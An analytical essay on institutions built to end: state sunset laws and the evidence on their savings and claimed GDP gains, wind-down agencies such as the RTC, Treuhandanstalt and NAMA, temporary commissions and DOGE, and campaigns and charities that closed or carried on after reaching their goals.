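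Baugus and Bose argue that states close just enough agencies to keep the threat of closure credible. They cite the Texas board that licensed dentists, which the legislature allowed to expire after the board failed to reach a compromise legislators wanted with another board. Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) later found evidence for the theory in the behaviour of "hybrid" legislatures, a form of part-time legislature.

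On this account, the sunset date works mainly as a deadline for renegotiation. This also fits the Texas commission's report that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. An agency can agree to give up some independence in exchange for another 12 years without accepting its own abolition.

But the theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any number of closures. Under the theory, few closures would mean that agencies had given in to the threat, and many would mean that the legislature was carrying it out. Better evidence would show that agencies change their behaviour as their expiry date approaches, while comparable agencies without one don't.

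### Whether the laws save money or reduce regulation

Texas's sunset commission estimates that its work has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. Little of this comes from closing agencies. The commission expects the changes made in 2025 to save about $135 million net over five years. Its staff attribute more than $147 million to a single change, which requires the prison system to place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner, so the other changes combined are expected to cost money.

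*The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) found that states with sunset laws spent less and provided more services. The effect was strongest where the law covered all agencies created by statute. Waller similarly attributed the savings to closer oversight of officials rather than to closures. That explanation is plausible because closing small licensing boards saves too little to show up in a state budget.

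The finding is less certain than it sounds. Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison from the same dissertation, in which states with sunset laws spent only slightly less than the others, a statistically insignificant difference. The larger effect presumably appears only after adjusting for other differences between the states, so it depends on whether those adjustments are right. States didn't adopt the laws at random. Daniels found that states usually slow to adopt new policies were among the quickest to adopt sunset laws, perhaps because their legislatures already had weaker control over their agencies.

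The evidence is more favourable for regulation. Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared the review procedures of all fifty states and concluded that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. They found some benefit from requiring officials to estimate a rule's cost to the state budget or to propose cheaper alternatives, and only limited evidence that review by the legislature or an independent agency reduced new regulation. That ranking makes sense if sunset provisions work by changing the default, since an expiring rule lapses unless somebody renews it, while a reviewer who objects to a rule still has to get somebody to repeal it. Because the study covered the review of regulations, its result probably tells us more about expiring rules than about expiring agencies. It also doesn't show whether the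 rules that disappeared were bad ones.

### Could a sunset law raise income by 27%?

The largest claimed benefit by far comes from Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* (2025). Using about sixty years of state data, they estimate that adopting sunset provisions is associated with a rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in real GDP per person within ten years, according to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute.

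Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the adopting states with the change elsewhere over the same period. If income per person rose from $30,000 to $40,000 in states that adopted the law and from $30,000 to $36,000 in states that didn't, the estimated effect of the law would be $4,000 per person. This estimate is correct only if income would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. Jones and Quandt make the weaker assumption that the increases would have been the same after adjusting for certain differences between the groups.

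A gain of 27% over ten years works out to about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. US income per person has grown roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a typical adopting state would have had to more than double its growth rate for a decade. The proposed cause is the review of bodies such as Maryland's State Board of Electrologists, which regulated hair removal until the state replaced it with a committee under its nursing board.

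The $1.1 billion that Texas claims to have saved over four decades is less than $40 for each of its roughly 30 million people, compared with an estimated gain of $9,000 per person. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ending a bad regulation can help the economy without saving the state any money, as may have happened with Florida's trucking rates. But deregulation would have to be worth hundreds of times the budget savings to reach $9,000 per person.

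Timing is a more likely explanation for part of the result. By Daniels's list, 23 of the 36 adopting states passed their laws in 1976 or 1977. They included Alaska, Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma, which were all about to gain from the oil boom of the late 1970s. Statistical adjustments can remove some of this effect, but it is hard to know whether they have removed enough.

Quandt also writes that excluding states without a good match made the average effect "meaningfully smaller", which suggested that a subset of states was driving the largest estimates. Some groups of adopters had sizable gains, while others had small or negative ones. The main estimate also varies widely between versions. The abstract published with the data for *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) gives a gain of 59.8%, or $14,000 per person. Because the estimate can more than double under one set of choices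 and shrink substantially under another, it is not a good guide to what a state should expect.

So 27% isn't credible as the effect of a typical sunset law. A much smaller benefit is possible. Quandt thinks that the first reviews clear a backlog of low-value agencies and that the gains taper off after about five years, an explanation that fits the closure counts.

The study also examined states that put expiry dates on rules. It compared them with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixes of other states chosen to resemble each adopting state before its law passed. Tennessee came out about $3,000 per person ahead of its synthetic control after adopting such a law in 1991. Its law is unusually strict, because new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. But according to *New Research*, published by Quandt's employer, the Cicero Institute, the results for New Hampshire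 and Utah were inconclusive, and Idaho's version was too recent to evaluate fully. Tennessee is therefore the only clear success among the four states, and its economy could have pulled ahead for reasons unrelated to its rules.

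## Public bodies created to finish one job and close

Governments sometimes create a body for a job that can be finished, such as selling a stock of seized property or writing a single report, and also give it a closing date. The better such a body does its job, the less reason there is to keep it. A licensing board, by contrast, always has work because new people enter the trade every year, so the case for keeping it is about as strong at its sunset date as it was at the last review.

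Suppose an agency starts with 10,000 repossessed houses and sells 40% of its remaining stock each year. It gets $20,000 more per house than another department would, and it costs $10 million a year to run. In the first year it sells 4,000 houses, for a gain of $80 million. The gain falls to $48 million in the second year and about $10.4 million in the fifth, barely covering the agency's running cost. In the sixth year it would be about $6.2 million, less than that cost. The agency should close after five years and transfer the nearly 800 unsold houses to the other department.

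This works only if the agency stops receiving new houses. If 4,000 came in every year, the stock would stay at 10,000 and there would be as much reason to make the agency permanent as the licensing board. The law therefore needs to set both a date after which the agency takes on no more work and a date on which it closes. Staff have a reason to work slowly, because every sale brings them closer to losing their jobs, and the closing date limits how much they can gain by doing so.

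### The Resolution Trust Corporation

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) in August 1989 to deal with failed savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Deregulation then let them make riskier loans. By 1986, 441 thrifts were insolvent, and so was the federal fund that insured their deposits.

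The RTC took control of failed thrifts, protected their insured depositors and sold the thrifts' assets. Sometimes it paid a healthy institution to take over a thrift with most of its assets. In other cases it paid off the depositors, or moved their accounts to another institution, and kept assets to sell later.

The Resolution Trust Corporation inherited 262 thrifts from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had been running them while Congress debated the law. It eventually took over 747, with $403 billion in assets. When Congress set the agency's deadlines, the government expected a little over 400 thrifts with about $200 billion in assets, but within a year it had raised its estimate to 700 or 800 thrifts.

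The Resolution Trust Corporation's funding was less predictable than its closing date. The initial $50 billion was far too little, and Congress disliked voting for more. Some members wanted particular regions or taxpayers to bear more of the cost. Some of these proposals had little chance of becoming law but made an already contentious bill harder to pass (Davison 2014, *The Resolution Trust Corporation and Congress, 1989-1993, Part II*).

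In December 1991 Congress approved another $25 billion, but the RTC could commit it only until 1 April 1992. It had used $6.7 billion by then, and Congress didn't release the other $18.3 billion until December 1993. For about 20 months the RTC had no new money to cover losses, so it could close few of the thrifts it held, and many of them went on losing money.

| Year | Failed thrifts the RTC took on | Their assets | New money for losses |
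|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 318 | $134.5 billion | $50.1 billion |
| 1990 | 213 | $129.7 billion | None |
| 1991 | 144 | $78.9 billion | $36.7 billion |
| 1992 | 59 | $44.2 billion | None |
| 1993 | 9 | $6.1 billion | $18.3 billion |
| 1994 | 2 | $0.1 billion | None |
| 1995 | 2 | $0.4 billion | None |

The assets in the table total $394 billion rather than $403 billion because they exclude amounts the thrifts had already set aside for losses.

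Congress twice extended the deadline for the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) to take on failed thrifts, from August 1992 to October 1993 and then to the end of June 1995. But the 1993 law that gave the second extension also moved the RTC's closing date up from the end of 1996 to the end of 1995. The FDIC would handle any later failures through a permanent insurance fund, so a new failure was no longer a reason to keep the RTC open.

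The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) closed its last thrift in May 1995 and shut down on 31 December, when its remaining $7.7 billion of assets went to the FDIC. It finished a year before the original deadline because Congress changed the date, so the early finish isn't evidence that its managers volunteered to stop. They did have less to lose from closing by then. The RTC reported that the assets under its control had fallen by 61% during 1994, to $25 billion, and its permanent staff had some rights to jobs at the FDIC.

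### Whether the deadline forced cheap sales

Buyers who know that a seller must close by a set date have a reason to wait until that date is near. Throughout the life of the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), critics complained that it sold assets too cheaply, but they also complained that it was too slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* (2008), critics first said that it was closing thrifts too slowly. It sped up, which left it with more assets, and concern about low prices soon gave way to pressure to sell faster.

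In mid-1990 the Resolution Trust Corporation began selling assets in bulk instead of one at a time. Critics said this reduced competition among bidders, gave some large investors "sweetheart deals" and pushed down local property prices.

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) usually cited its overall recovery rate. By the end of 1995, it had collected $397 billion on assets with a book value of $459 billion, or 87%. But much of this came from assets that were easy to turn into cash. According to RTC figures to May 1995, it recovered 98% on securities and 96% on home mortgages, but only 55% on real estate.

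The recovery rate also dropped near the end. By the end of 1994 the RTC had collected $385 billion on $439 billion of assets. Subtracting those totals from the final ones leaves about $12 billion collected on $20 billion of assets during 1995, or roughly 60%. The RTC had already sold most of the good assets, and the remaining buildings and bad loans would have brought in a smaller share of their book value at any speed, so the drop alone doesn't show that the deadline caused the fire sale critics feared. Measuring the deadline's effect would require comparing similar buildings sold early and late.

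The best reply to the critics is that waiting also costs money. The owner of an empty office block has to pay for guards, taxes, repairs and interest on the money tied up in it. If these come to 10% of its value a year, a block that would sell for $1 million today has to sell for $1.21 million in two years to break even. The deadline was also less strict than it looked, because the FDIC would take whatever was left. A buyer who held out until the last week therefore couldn't count on a bargain.

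The RTC also found a way to sell quickly and still share in any later rise in prices. In an "equity partnership", a private investor bought part of a pool of assets and managed the sales, while the RTC kept the rest. In one deal with Colony Capital, a Los Angeles firm, the pool held 119 assets with a book value of $480 million. Colony paid 25% of the purchase price, and the RTC received 75% of the cash from sales until it had recovered the value of its own share. After that, they split the cash equally.

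Suppose a pool of assets is priced at $100 million and the investor pays $25 million. The RTC then receives 75% of the first $100 million the assets bring in and half of anything above that. If they bring in $200 million, the RTC gets $150 million including the initial payment, compared with $100 million from an outright sale. If they bring in only $60 million, it gets $70 million. The partnership let the RTC hand over management of the assets before it closed, but the government still carried much of the risk.

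Even with 87% recovered, the cost to taxpayers was an estimated $87.6 billion, according to Lawson (2020), which also notes weak internal controls and contracting problems. Some of that cost arose because the thrifts were already insolvent when the RTC took them over and funding delays let their losses grow, not because the RTC sold too fast.

### Germany's quick sale and Ireland's slow one

The Treuhandanstalt was the agency that privatized East Germany's economy. East Germany's government set it up in March 1990, and it became responsible for about 8,500 state firms with some four million workers. Its founding law set no closing date, but its managers aimed to finish by the end of 1994 and largely did.

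Detlev Rohwedder, who led the Treuhandanstalt until his assassination in 1991, had estimated that East Germany's state-owned firms were worth about DM 600 billion. Instead, the agency ended with a deficit of roughly DM 250 billion. Critics blamed it for selling the firms in four years to buyers who knew it was in a hurry, and for closing some that might have recovered.

Selling quickly probably lowered some prices, but the firms had other problems. The monetary union of July 1990 converted East German wages into West German marks at one to one, which made many firms uncompetitive just as they were losing their customers in Eastern Europe. Many lost money every month, so waiting to sell them would have been expensive. The agency also accepted lower prices from buyers who promised jobs and investment, so if the buyers kept their promises, it bargained better than its deficit suggests.

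The Treuhandanstalt continued to exist in law after its closing date. The government renamed it on 1 January 1995 and kept it running, with fewer duties, to supervise the sale contracts and finish other work.

Ireland's government created the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA) in December 2009 to take bad property loans off the banks. According to its closing statement, NAMA bought loans with a face value of €74 billion for €31.8 billion, collected €48.5 billion in cash, repaid its debts and made a surplus of €5.6 billion for the state. The Irish Times' *Nama's State contribution reaches €5.6bn as wind-down almost complete* (2025) reports that NAMA had raised its surplus target several times over about a dozen years.

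Irish property prices recovered strongly while NAMA was selling, but NAMA made a surplus partly because it had paid only 43% of the loans' face value. The banks took the loss on the other 57%, and the state had to rescue them. NAMA collected about 66% of face value over sixteen years. The RTC recovered 55% on real estate and 75% on mortgages other than home loans in about six years. The two markets were too different to rank the agencies, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that selling slowly always recovers much more.

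NAMA's long life also gave it time to take on other work. Between 2014 and 2025 it funded or helped to deliver 44,566 homes, paying directly for about a third of them. Ireland needed the homes, and building them raised the value of the land, so this wasn't necessarily a distraction. But the need for housing doesn't run out the way a stock of bad loans does, and it could have become a reason to keep NAMA permanently.

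NAMA paid off its last debts in 2020. Its chief executive later said it was on course to finish operations by the end of 2025. The Irish Examiner's *Nama publishes roadmap for winding down by the end of 2025* describes the plan. On 17 December 2025 NAMA announced that the wind-down was substantially complete, with about €30 million of assets and five active legal cases left.

NAMA still couldn't close until parliament passed a law to dissolve it. A minister presented the bill for debate in May 2026, and NAMA dissolved on 1 August, when its remaining assets and cash moved to a unit of the state's treasury agency. The delay was short and apparently harmless. But NAMA would have stayed open unless parliament acted, whereas the RTC's closing date was already in law.

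### Commissions that end with a report

A temporary investigative commission has an even simpler task, which is to investigate and publish its findings. Once it has done so, another year of work would usually add little. Its members tend to have careers elsewhere, and they lose their budget and legal powers when the mandate ends.

In November 2002, Congress and President George W. Bush created a commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, with ten members, the power to compel testimony and 18 months to report. Members' other careers affected who would lead it from the start. Henry Kissinger, Bush's first choice as chairman, withdrew rather than disclose the clients of his consulting firm, and George Mitchell, the first vice-chairman, withdrew partly because he didn't want to leave his law firm.

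The 9/11 Commission asked for more time. The White House and the Speaker of the House resisted, but Congress gave it 60 more days to finish its report. The commission published the report on 22 July 2004 and closed on 21 August. The extension was easy to limit because it was for a specific task, and everybody could see when that task was done.

After the 9/11 Commission closed, its members formed a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press for their recommendations. Unlike the commission, the group relied on private money and had no power to summon witnesses. It graded the government's progress before closing at the end of 2005.

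The US base-closure commissions were temporary for a different reason. Members of Congress will fight to keep a military base in their own district, even if they agree that the country has too many. A temporary commission can choose the bases, take the blame, and dissolve before anyone can retaliate against it.

In the 2005 round, the Pentagon sent its list of proposed base closures to a nine-member commission in May. The commission held hearings, changed the list and reported to the president in September. He could accept or reject the whole list but couldn't pick out individual bases. Once he accepted it, the closures would go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within a limited time. The House voted 324 to 85 against such a resolution, and the list became binding in November. The commission's authority expired the following April, although the armed forces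 had until 2011 to carry out the closures.

The default favoured closure, as it does under a sunset law. But because the commission was short-lived, it couldn't begin another round of closures itself. Congress refused the Pentagon's repeated requests for one during the 2010s.

### The temporary organization behind DOGE

A closing date works differently when the job has no natural end. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that the businessman Elon Musk led in its first months. The order renamed an existing technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it. The temporary organization was to close on 4 July 2026, but its closure would not end anything else the order had created.

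DOGE's supporters presented its closing date as an advantage. Musk wrote that its final step would be to "delete itself" (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). But nobody could measure how much government waste remained, as the RTC could with its assets. Musk had also set a target of $2 trillion in savings, and DOGE later claimed $215 billion, a figure that independent bodies couldn't fully verify. Mansfield, in *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down*, cites a USA Today review which found that 30% of the contracts DOGE ended had already been paid, so cancelling them saved almost nothing.

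It is unclear exactly when DOGE stopped. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said that it "doesn't exist" (Reuters, *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). He later said that it might lack central leadership but that its principles were alive. Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still active.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, dates DOGE's legal end to 4 July 2026. It identified 206 people who had worked on DOGE from within the president's executive office, at least 128 of whom had left those jobs by the end of January 2026. These accounts are compatible if DOGE lost its leadership and most of its central staff in the first year, while the temporary organization continued to exist legally until its end date. An early end to the central operation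 is plausible, but it looks more like people drifting away than a decision to close because the work was finished. Musk had left in May 2025, when he reached the 130-day limit on his type of appointment.

The temporary DOGE organization ended on that date, but much of the rest of DOGE remained. The White House had asked for $35 million for the continuing US DOGE Service, and several former DOGE staff had moved to another temporary body, which redesigns government websites. More than a dozen lawsuits over DOGE's actions were still pending, according to People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down*.

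Some of the scrutiny of DOGE did end. Unlike the 9/11 Commission, DOGE did not have to publish its findings before it closed, and the White House budget director told Congress that he had no plans for a closing report. The Office of Government Ethics normally aims to review each agency's ethics programme every three or four years. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that the Office's officials had no plans to review the US DOGE Service in the next four years because the temporary organization inside it had ended.

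## Campaigns and charities that closed after reaching their goal

No law sets when a private campaign must close. If it wins, its leaders must decide what to do next, usually while they still have a trained staff, a list of donors and an office lease.

Suppose the invented charity that tests wells for arsenic has tested the last one. Its board could close it, give it a new goal such as removing lead pipes from schools (sociologists call this goal succession), or restate the old goal so that nobody can ever meet it. A charity that exists to "keep the county's water safe" will never finish, because safe water can always become unsafe again. Restating the goal is the easiest option, since it may take only a new sentence on the website, and the people who write it may not notice that they have made a decision.

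### Freedom to Marry

Evan Wolfson, an American lawyer, launched Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win same-sex marriage throughout the United States. A $2.5 million grant from the Evelyn & Walter Haas Jr. Fund had paid for the groundwork. According to Freedom to Marry's official history, the strategy was to win enough states and public support that the Supreme Court, or possibly Congress, would settle the matter nationally. Under this plan, the national decision that achieved the campaign's goal would also end the campaign.

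It is unclear when Wolfson committed to closing. In *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened*, he recalls that he and his colleagues made the promise while building the organization. But in a report carried by the radio station WCLK (2015) a few days after the ruling, he said closure had been the tentative plan for months. He may remember the promise as firmer than it was. Either way, he had a plan before the ruling. In January 2015, the month the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, he told employees that they would receive at least three months' pay after the decision and could use that time to look for other jobs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015).

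The US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage on 26 June 2015. Two weeks later, more than a thousand people attended a party to celebrate the victory and Freedom to Marry's "going out of business". By October, the group had closed its Washington office and stopped taking donations. Metro Weekly (2015) reported that most of its 30 staff were due to leave by December, while a few would stay to shut the remaining office in February. The group's last day was 29 February 2016.

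Wolfson and his colleagues helped staff find work at other groups, and some moved to a new campaign against discrimination already using the same New York office. They gave the organization's records to Yale University and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on an oral history. HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign* reports that every staff member who had been part of the win spent time organizing the archive and writing analyses of the campaign. This work probably explains much of the eight months it took to close.

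The organization, which had a charity and a separate lobbying arm, had little money left at the end of 2015. The charity had net assets of $374,052, according to ProPublica's *Freedom To Marry Inc*, and the lobbying arm had about $1.79 million, according to Siviq, which republishes tax data. Together that was about a quarter of what the two had spent during the year. Both balances were zero by the end of 2016. Wolfson writes that most of the remaining assets went to partner organizations and some to a new fund for marriage campaigns abroad.

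The charity's leaders could probably have kept it going. It had raised $6.5 million in 2015, almost all of it in donations, and its staff were in demand. But the leaders would have had to persuade donors to give similar sums to a different cause, and some of those donors were leaving. The Civil Marriage Collaborative, through which several foundations had funded work on marriage for eleven years, also prepared to shut down in 2016, according to Proteus Fund's *Hearts & Minds*.

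Some people thought Freedom to Marry was closing too soon. Reason magazine reported a sociologist's comparison with school segregation, which persisted in parts of the South for years after the Supreme Court ruled against it. It's a fair worry, since a court can also reverse itself. In 2022 Congress passed a law to protect same-sex marriages in case that happened, and other groups had to do the lobbying. But closing the campaign didn't leave the ruling undefended, because the legal organizations that had argued the marriage cases were still open and had lawyers to enforce it.

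### The groups that ended Prohibition

William Stayton, a former naval officer, started the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in November 1918, shortly before the Eighteenth Amendment wrote a ban on alcohol into the US Constitution. The states finished repealing the ban on 5 December 1933. That night 170 of the association's directors dined at the Waldorf Astoria in New York and had their first legal drinks in fourteen years.

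The executive committee planned to dissolve the association at the end of the evening. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) records that some directors objected, perhaps carried away by "feelings of camaraderie, achievement, or power". When the board met the next morning, nobody resisted and the association disbanded. The dispute was minor, but it shows that some directors wanted to continue even on the day they won.

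The other main repeal groups closed just as quickly, with one exception. In September, members of the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform had decided to close it as soon as they won repeal. It held its last meeting on 7 December, and a committee later put $30,000 of the leftover money into a graduate fellowship and gave $5,000 to a boys' club. The Voluntary Committee of Lawyers had no money left, so its treasurer wrote a personal cheque for $6.66 to cover an overdrawn account and closed the books. The exception was the Crusaders, whom Kyvig calls the weakest of the groups. They planned to carry on but soon dwindled.

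The association's leaders dissolved it but kept working together. They kept a small Washington office under Stayton, partly to monitor President Roosevelt's New Deal, which they saw as another federal power grab. In August 1934 many of them launched the American Liberty League to fight the New Deal. Kyvig writes that the league "practically reincarnated" the association, with several of the same officers and the old membership lists. The league's biggest donors were the du Pont brothers and John Raskob, all veterans of the repeal campaign.

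The association could therefore have kept its funding if it had changed its goal, but it would not have kept its public support. Millions of people had voted for repeal without sharing the leaders' views on federal power, and during the Depression they cared more about economic relief. Roosevelt won re-election in 1936 with over 60% of the vote, and the league faded. If the association had taken up the new cause under its old name, it might well have faded too and damaged its reputation more directly.

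### A campaign with the date in its name

Jubilee 2000 began in Britain in 1996 as a campaign to cancel the poorest countries' unpayable debts by 2000. Within four years it had networks in more than 60 countries, and more than 20 million people had signed its petition. It closed at the end of December 2000, as planned.

Jubilee 2000 belongs here only in part, because its leaders disbanded the campaign when they had promised to but before it had reached its goal. In early December, the campaign admitted that creditors had scheduled only about a third of the $300 billion in debt for cancellation, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 will disband as planned* (2000).

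The debt campaign's millennium deadline gave churches and celebrities a reason to act at once, but opponents also knew how long they had to hold out. Probe International's *Third world debt may soon lose the spotlight* (2000) pictured officials at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund counting the days until the campaign closed. Freedom to Marry was to close only after it won, so delay by its opponents would only have kept it open longer.

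Some Jubilee 2000 campaigners immediately set up Drop the Debt, which had seven months to win deeper debt cancellation at the Genoa summit of the G8, the leading industrial countries plus Russia. Its director, Adrian Lovett, recalled that many people had expected debt campaigning to disappear along with Jubilee 2000, and that journalists had routinely written as though the problem had been dealt with. In its closing email, Drop the Debt (2001) told supporters that it had failed to win the agreement it wanted but was ending as planned. A longer-term British campaign took over, and the G8 agreed to further debt relief in 2005.

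A campaign that has missed its goal has a good excuse for an extension, but these campaigners twice chose not to extend theirs. They gave up less than it might seem, because only the brand and the budget ended. Organizations that several of the campaigners had helped to prepare took over the cause.

### The river-blindness programmes

Public-health programmes can also have clear goals, but the goals may change as the tools improve. The Onchocerciasis Control Programme began work in West Africa in 1974 to fight river blindness (onchocerciasis), which is caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies spread. It mainly sprayed insecticide from the air onto the flies' breeding sites. Adult worms can live in a person for up to about fifteen years, so the programme had the long but finite task of suppressing the flies until the worms died out.

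The Onchocerciasis Control Programme ran for 28 years, cost $556 million and had controlled river blindness in ten of its eleven countries when it closed in 2002, according to *40 Years of the APOC Partnership* (Roungou, Yameogo and colleagues, 2015). The exception was Sierra Leone, where civil war had interrupted the work. *The Impact of Onchocerciasis Elimination Measures in Africa* reports a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that the programme saved 600,000 people from blindness.

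"Controlled" meant that river blindness was no longer a public-health problem, although the parasite was still there. A second programme, the African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control (APOC), had started in 1995 in countries the first programme didn't cover, using community volunteers to hand out the drug ivermectin. *Reaching the last mile* notes that in 2007 APOC also received a mandate to help the original countries when they needed it.

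APOC initially aimed for control, but later adopted elimination as its goal because evidence from places with at least ten years of good treatment suggested that the drug could stop transmission. In December 2011, its governing body asked for a costed plan with a "new expanded strategic direction" beyond 2015, when APOC's mandate was due to end (APOC, 2012).

Evidence supported APOC's change of goal from control to elimination, which is harder but still achievable, though a cynic could see the change as a way to stay in business. However, the governing body did not keep APOC open to pursue the new goal. In December 2013 it endorsed a new organization that would also tackle elephantiasis, according to WHO's *APOC's Governing Body Endorses the Creation of New Entity to Succeed APOC* (2013). A year later the affected countries, charities and donors agreed to close APOC by the end of 2015, and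 it shut on 31 December. National governments continued distributing the drug with the successor's support.

Only the first of the two programmes is a good example of closing after success, and even then the countries needed help held in reserve. APOC closed without meeting its final goal.

### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

The March of Dimes is the usual example of an organization that reached its goal and carried on. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralysed by polio, created it in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a different mission* quotes the foundation's mission, which was to "lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease. Roosevelt's former law partner Basil O'Connor ran it. The comedian Eddie Cantor coined the name "March of Dimes" for an appeal that asked radio listeners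 to post dimes to the White House.

The foundation paid for the care of polio patients and for research on a vaccine. By 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all US donations to health charities, according to PBS, although heart disease, cancer and tuberculosis were all bigger threats. In April 1955 the government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had funded, and polio cases soon fell steeply.

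The sociologist David Sills was studying the foundation at the time and published his book *The Volunteers* in 1957. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* frames the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done. Earlier sociologists had worried mostly about goal displacement, in which officials come to care more about rules and procedures than about their purpose. Sills was interested in a change that members can make openly, which he called the succession of goals. An organization meets its first goal, or loses it, and adopts another.

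Sills, writing before the foundation had announced any new goals, expected it to find some and thought it was well suited to do so. National headquarters set policy and the roughly 3,000 local chapters carried it out, so O'Connor could change direction without negotiating with each chapter. Many volunteers also saw the foundation as more than a campaign against a single disease. They valued the way it worked and their own part in it, and could imagine it working on something else.

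In 1958 O'Connor added birth defects and arthritis to the organization's work, and birth defects became its main focus. The organization took March of Dimes as its official name in 1979 and now works on the health of mothers and babies.

The March of Dimes had good reasons to stay open after the first polio vaccine, so it is unfair to treat its story, as people often do, as a warning about organizations that won't close. The vaccine did not help people who were already paralysed, and a second, oral vaccine was still in development. More importantly, closing would have broken up a national network of experienced volunteer fundraisers that would have been hard to rebuild. Many donors might have stopped giving rather than send the same money to cancer research. Birth defects had no charity of comparable size, and in later decades the March of Dimes campaigned for newborn screening and for adding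 folic acid to flour, which prevents some serious defects.

Donors also had a say, because the foundation depended on small gifts that people renewed each year, and anyone who cared only about polio could stop giving after 1958. People give to familiar names out of habit, which weakens this check, but an endowed charity doesn't face it at all.

None of this proves that continuing was the best use of the money. The foundation's share of health donations had always been much larger than polio's share of illness, and some donors might have given to fight a deadlier disease if its appeals had stopped. Settling the question would require knowing where the donations would otherwise have gone. Still, continuing was at least defensible, and a rule that every successful charity must close would have prevented it.

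### What made it easier to close

The marriage and repeal campaigns had a clear end point. Same-sex couples gained the right to marry in every state on 26 June 2015, for example. Polio had no such day. The licensing of the vaccine came close, but children still caught the disease and survivors still needed care. A clear end point doesn't force an organization to close, but it makes pretending that the work isn't done awkward. An organization with broader goals can also declare itself finished. Empire State Pride Agenda, a New York group that worked on a range of gay and transgender issues, announced its closure in December 2015, according to the Washington Blade (2016).

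Closing is also easier for an organization with little to give up. The marriage campaign had enough money for a few months and the repeal lawyers had an overdraft, whereas O'Connor would have had to dismantle a network of chapters in almost every county. Much of that network's value would have disappeared immediately, because an organization can't transfer volunteers' loyalty as it can cash.

Donors who give for one purpose also make closure more likely, since their funding tends to stop when the purpose is met. The Haas fund and the Civil Marriage Collaborative fit this pattern. The du Ponts don't, because they went on to fund the next campaign.

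Announcing a closure early seems to help mainly the people who work there. Wolfson believed that the promise to close helped the campaign succeed, because nobody was planning for its survival. He isn't a neutral judge, but the January pay guarantee did give staff a reason to stay until the ruling without worrying about what came after. An early announcement isn't essential, however. The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, announced its closure about a month after the ruling, and The Advocate (2015) called the news unexpected.

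### The trouble with choosing cases that closed

These comparisons can suggest causes but can't establish them, because most of the cases are famous for having closed. Suppose 200 campaigns win and 20 of them close. If 18 of those 20 had a goal as clear as a court ruling, and so did 162 of the 180 that carried on, then the chance of closing was 10% with or without a clear goal. Someone who studied only the closures would find a clear goal in 90% of them and might wrongly conclude that clarity leads to closure.

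The March of Dimes doesn't fix this selection problem, since sociologists chose it because it continued after reaching its goal. A better method is to take a single victory and follow every organization that shared in it. The closest example is the repeal of Prohibition. Of the four groups Kyvig discusses, three closed before the victory or within days of it, and the one that stayed open was the weakest, which counts against the idea that organizations close only when they are too weak to continue. But four groups are very few, and their leaders knew and admired one another, so one decision to close may have encouraged the next. A larger comparison would need a list of campaigns that won, including those that quietly moved on to something else, and charity registers don't identify them.

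## Why some donors set an end date for their foundation

The March of Dimes could carry on after the polio vaccine only because people kept donating. A foundation with an endowment, a fund whose investment returns pay for its grants, keeps receiving income without new donations, even if its purpose disappears or its trustees lose interest. Donors who set an end date are often trying to address this problem, though some fear that a foundation will follow its dead founder's wishes for too long and others fear that it will stop following them.

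### Turgot and Mill on dead founders

The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, wrote the article "Foundation" in 1756 for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. It appeared in 1757 and is available in English in *Encyclopedic Liberty*. Turgot wanted people to stop creating foundations, by which he meant mostly hospitals, convents and funds for the poor.

Turgot doubted that founders knew enough to do good. He thought that free food at convent gates rewarded idleness and so produced more poverty, though his evidence was little more than travellers' reports from Spain and Italy. He also argued that a founder can't pass on his zeal. In his example, a first-time visitor to a hospital ward is horrified, but the people who work there every day chat over the groans of the sick. He thought a guaranteed income gave them no reason to try harder, and that any inspectors would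 soon need supervision themselves.

Turgot argued that even a foundation that stayed exactly as its founder intended would fail, because needs change. Europe was "still covered with leper hospitals", although leprosy had almost vanished. Such places survived because some people profited from them and because closing them took so long. He wrote that private bodies "ought not to exist a moment after they have ceased to be useful", and he preferred voluntary subscriptions, which stop when the need does.

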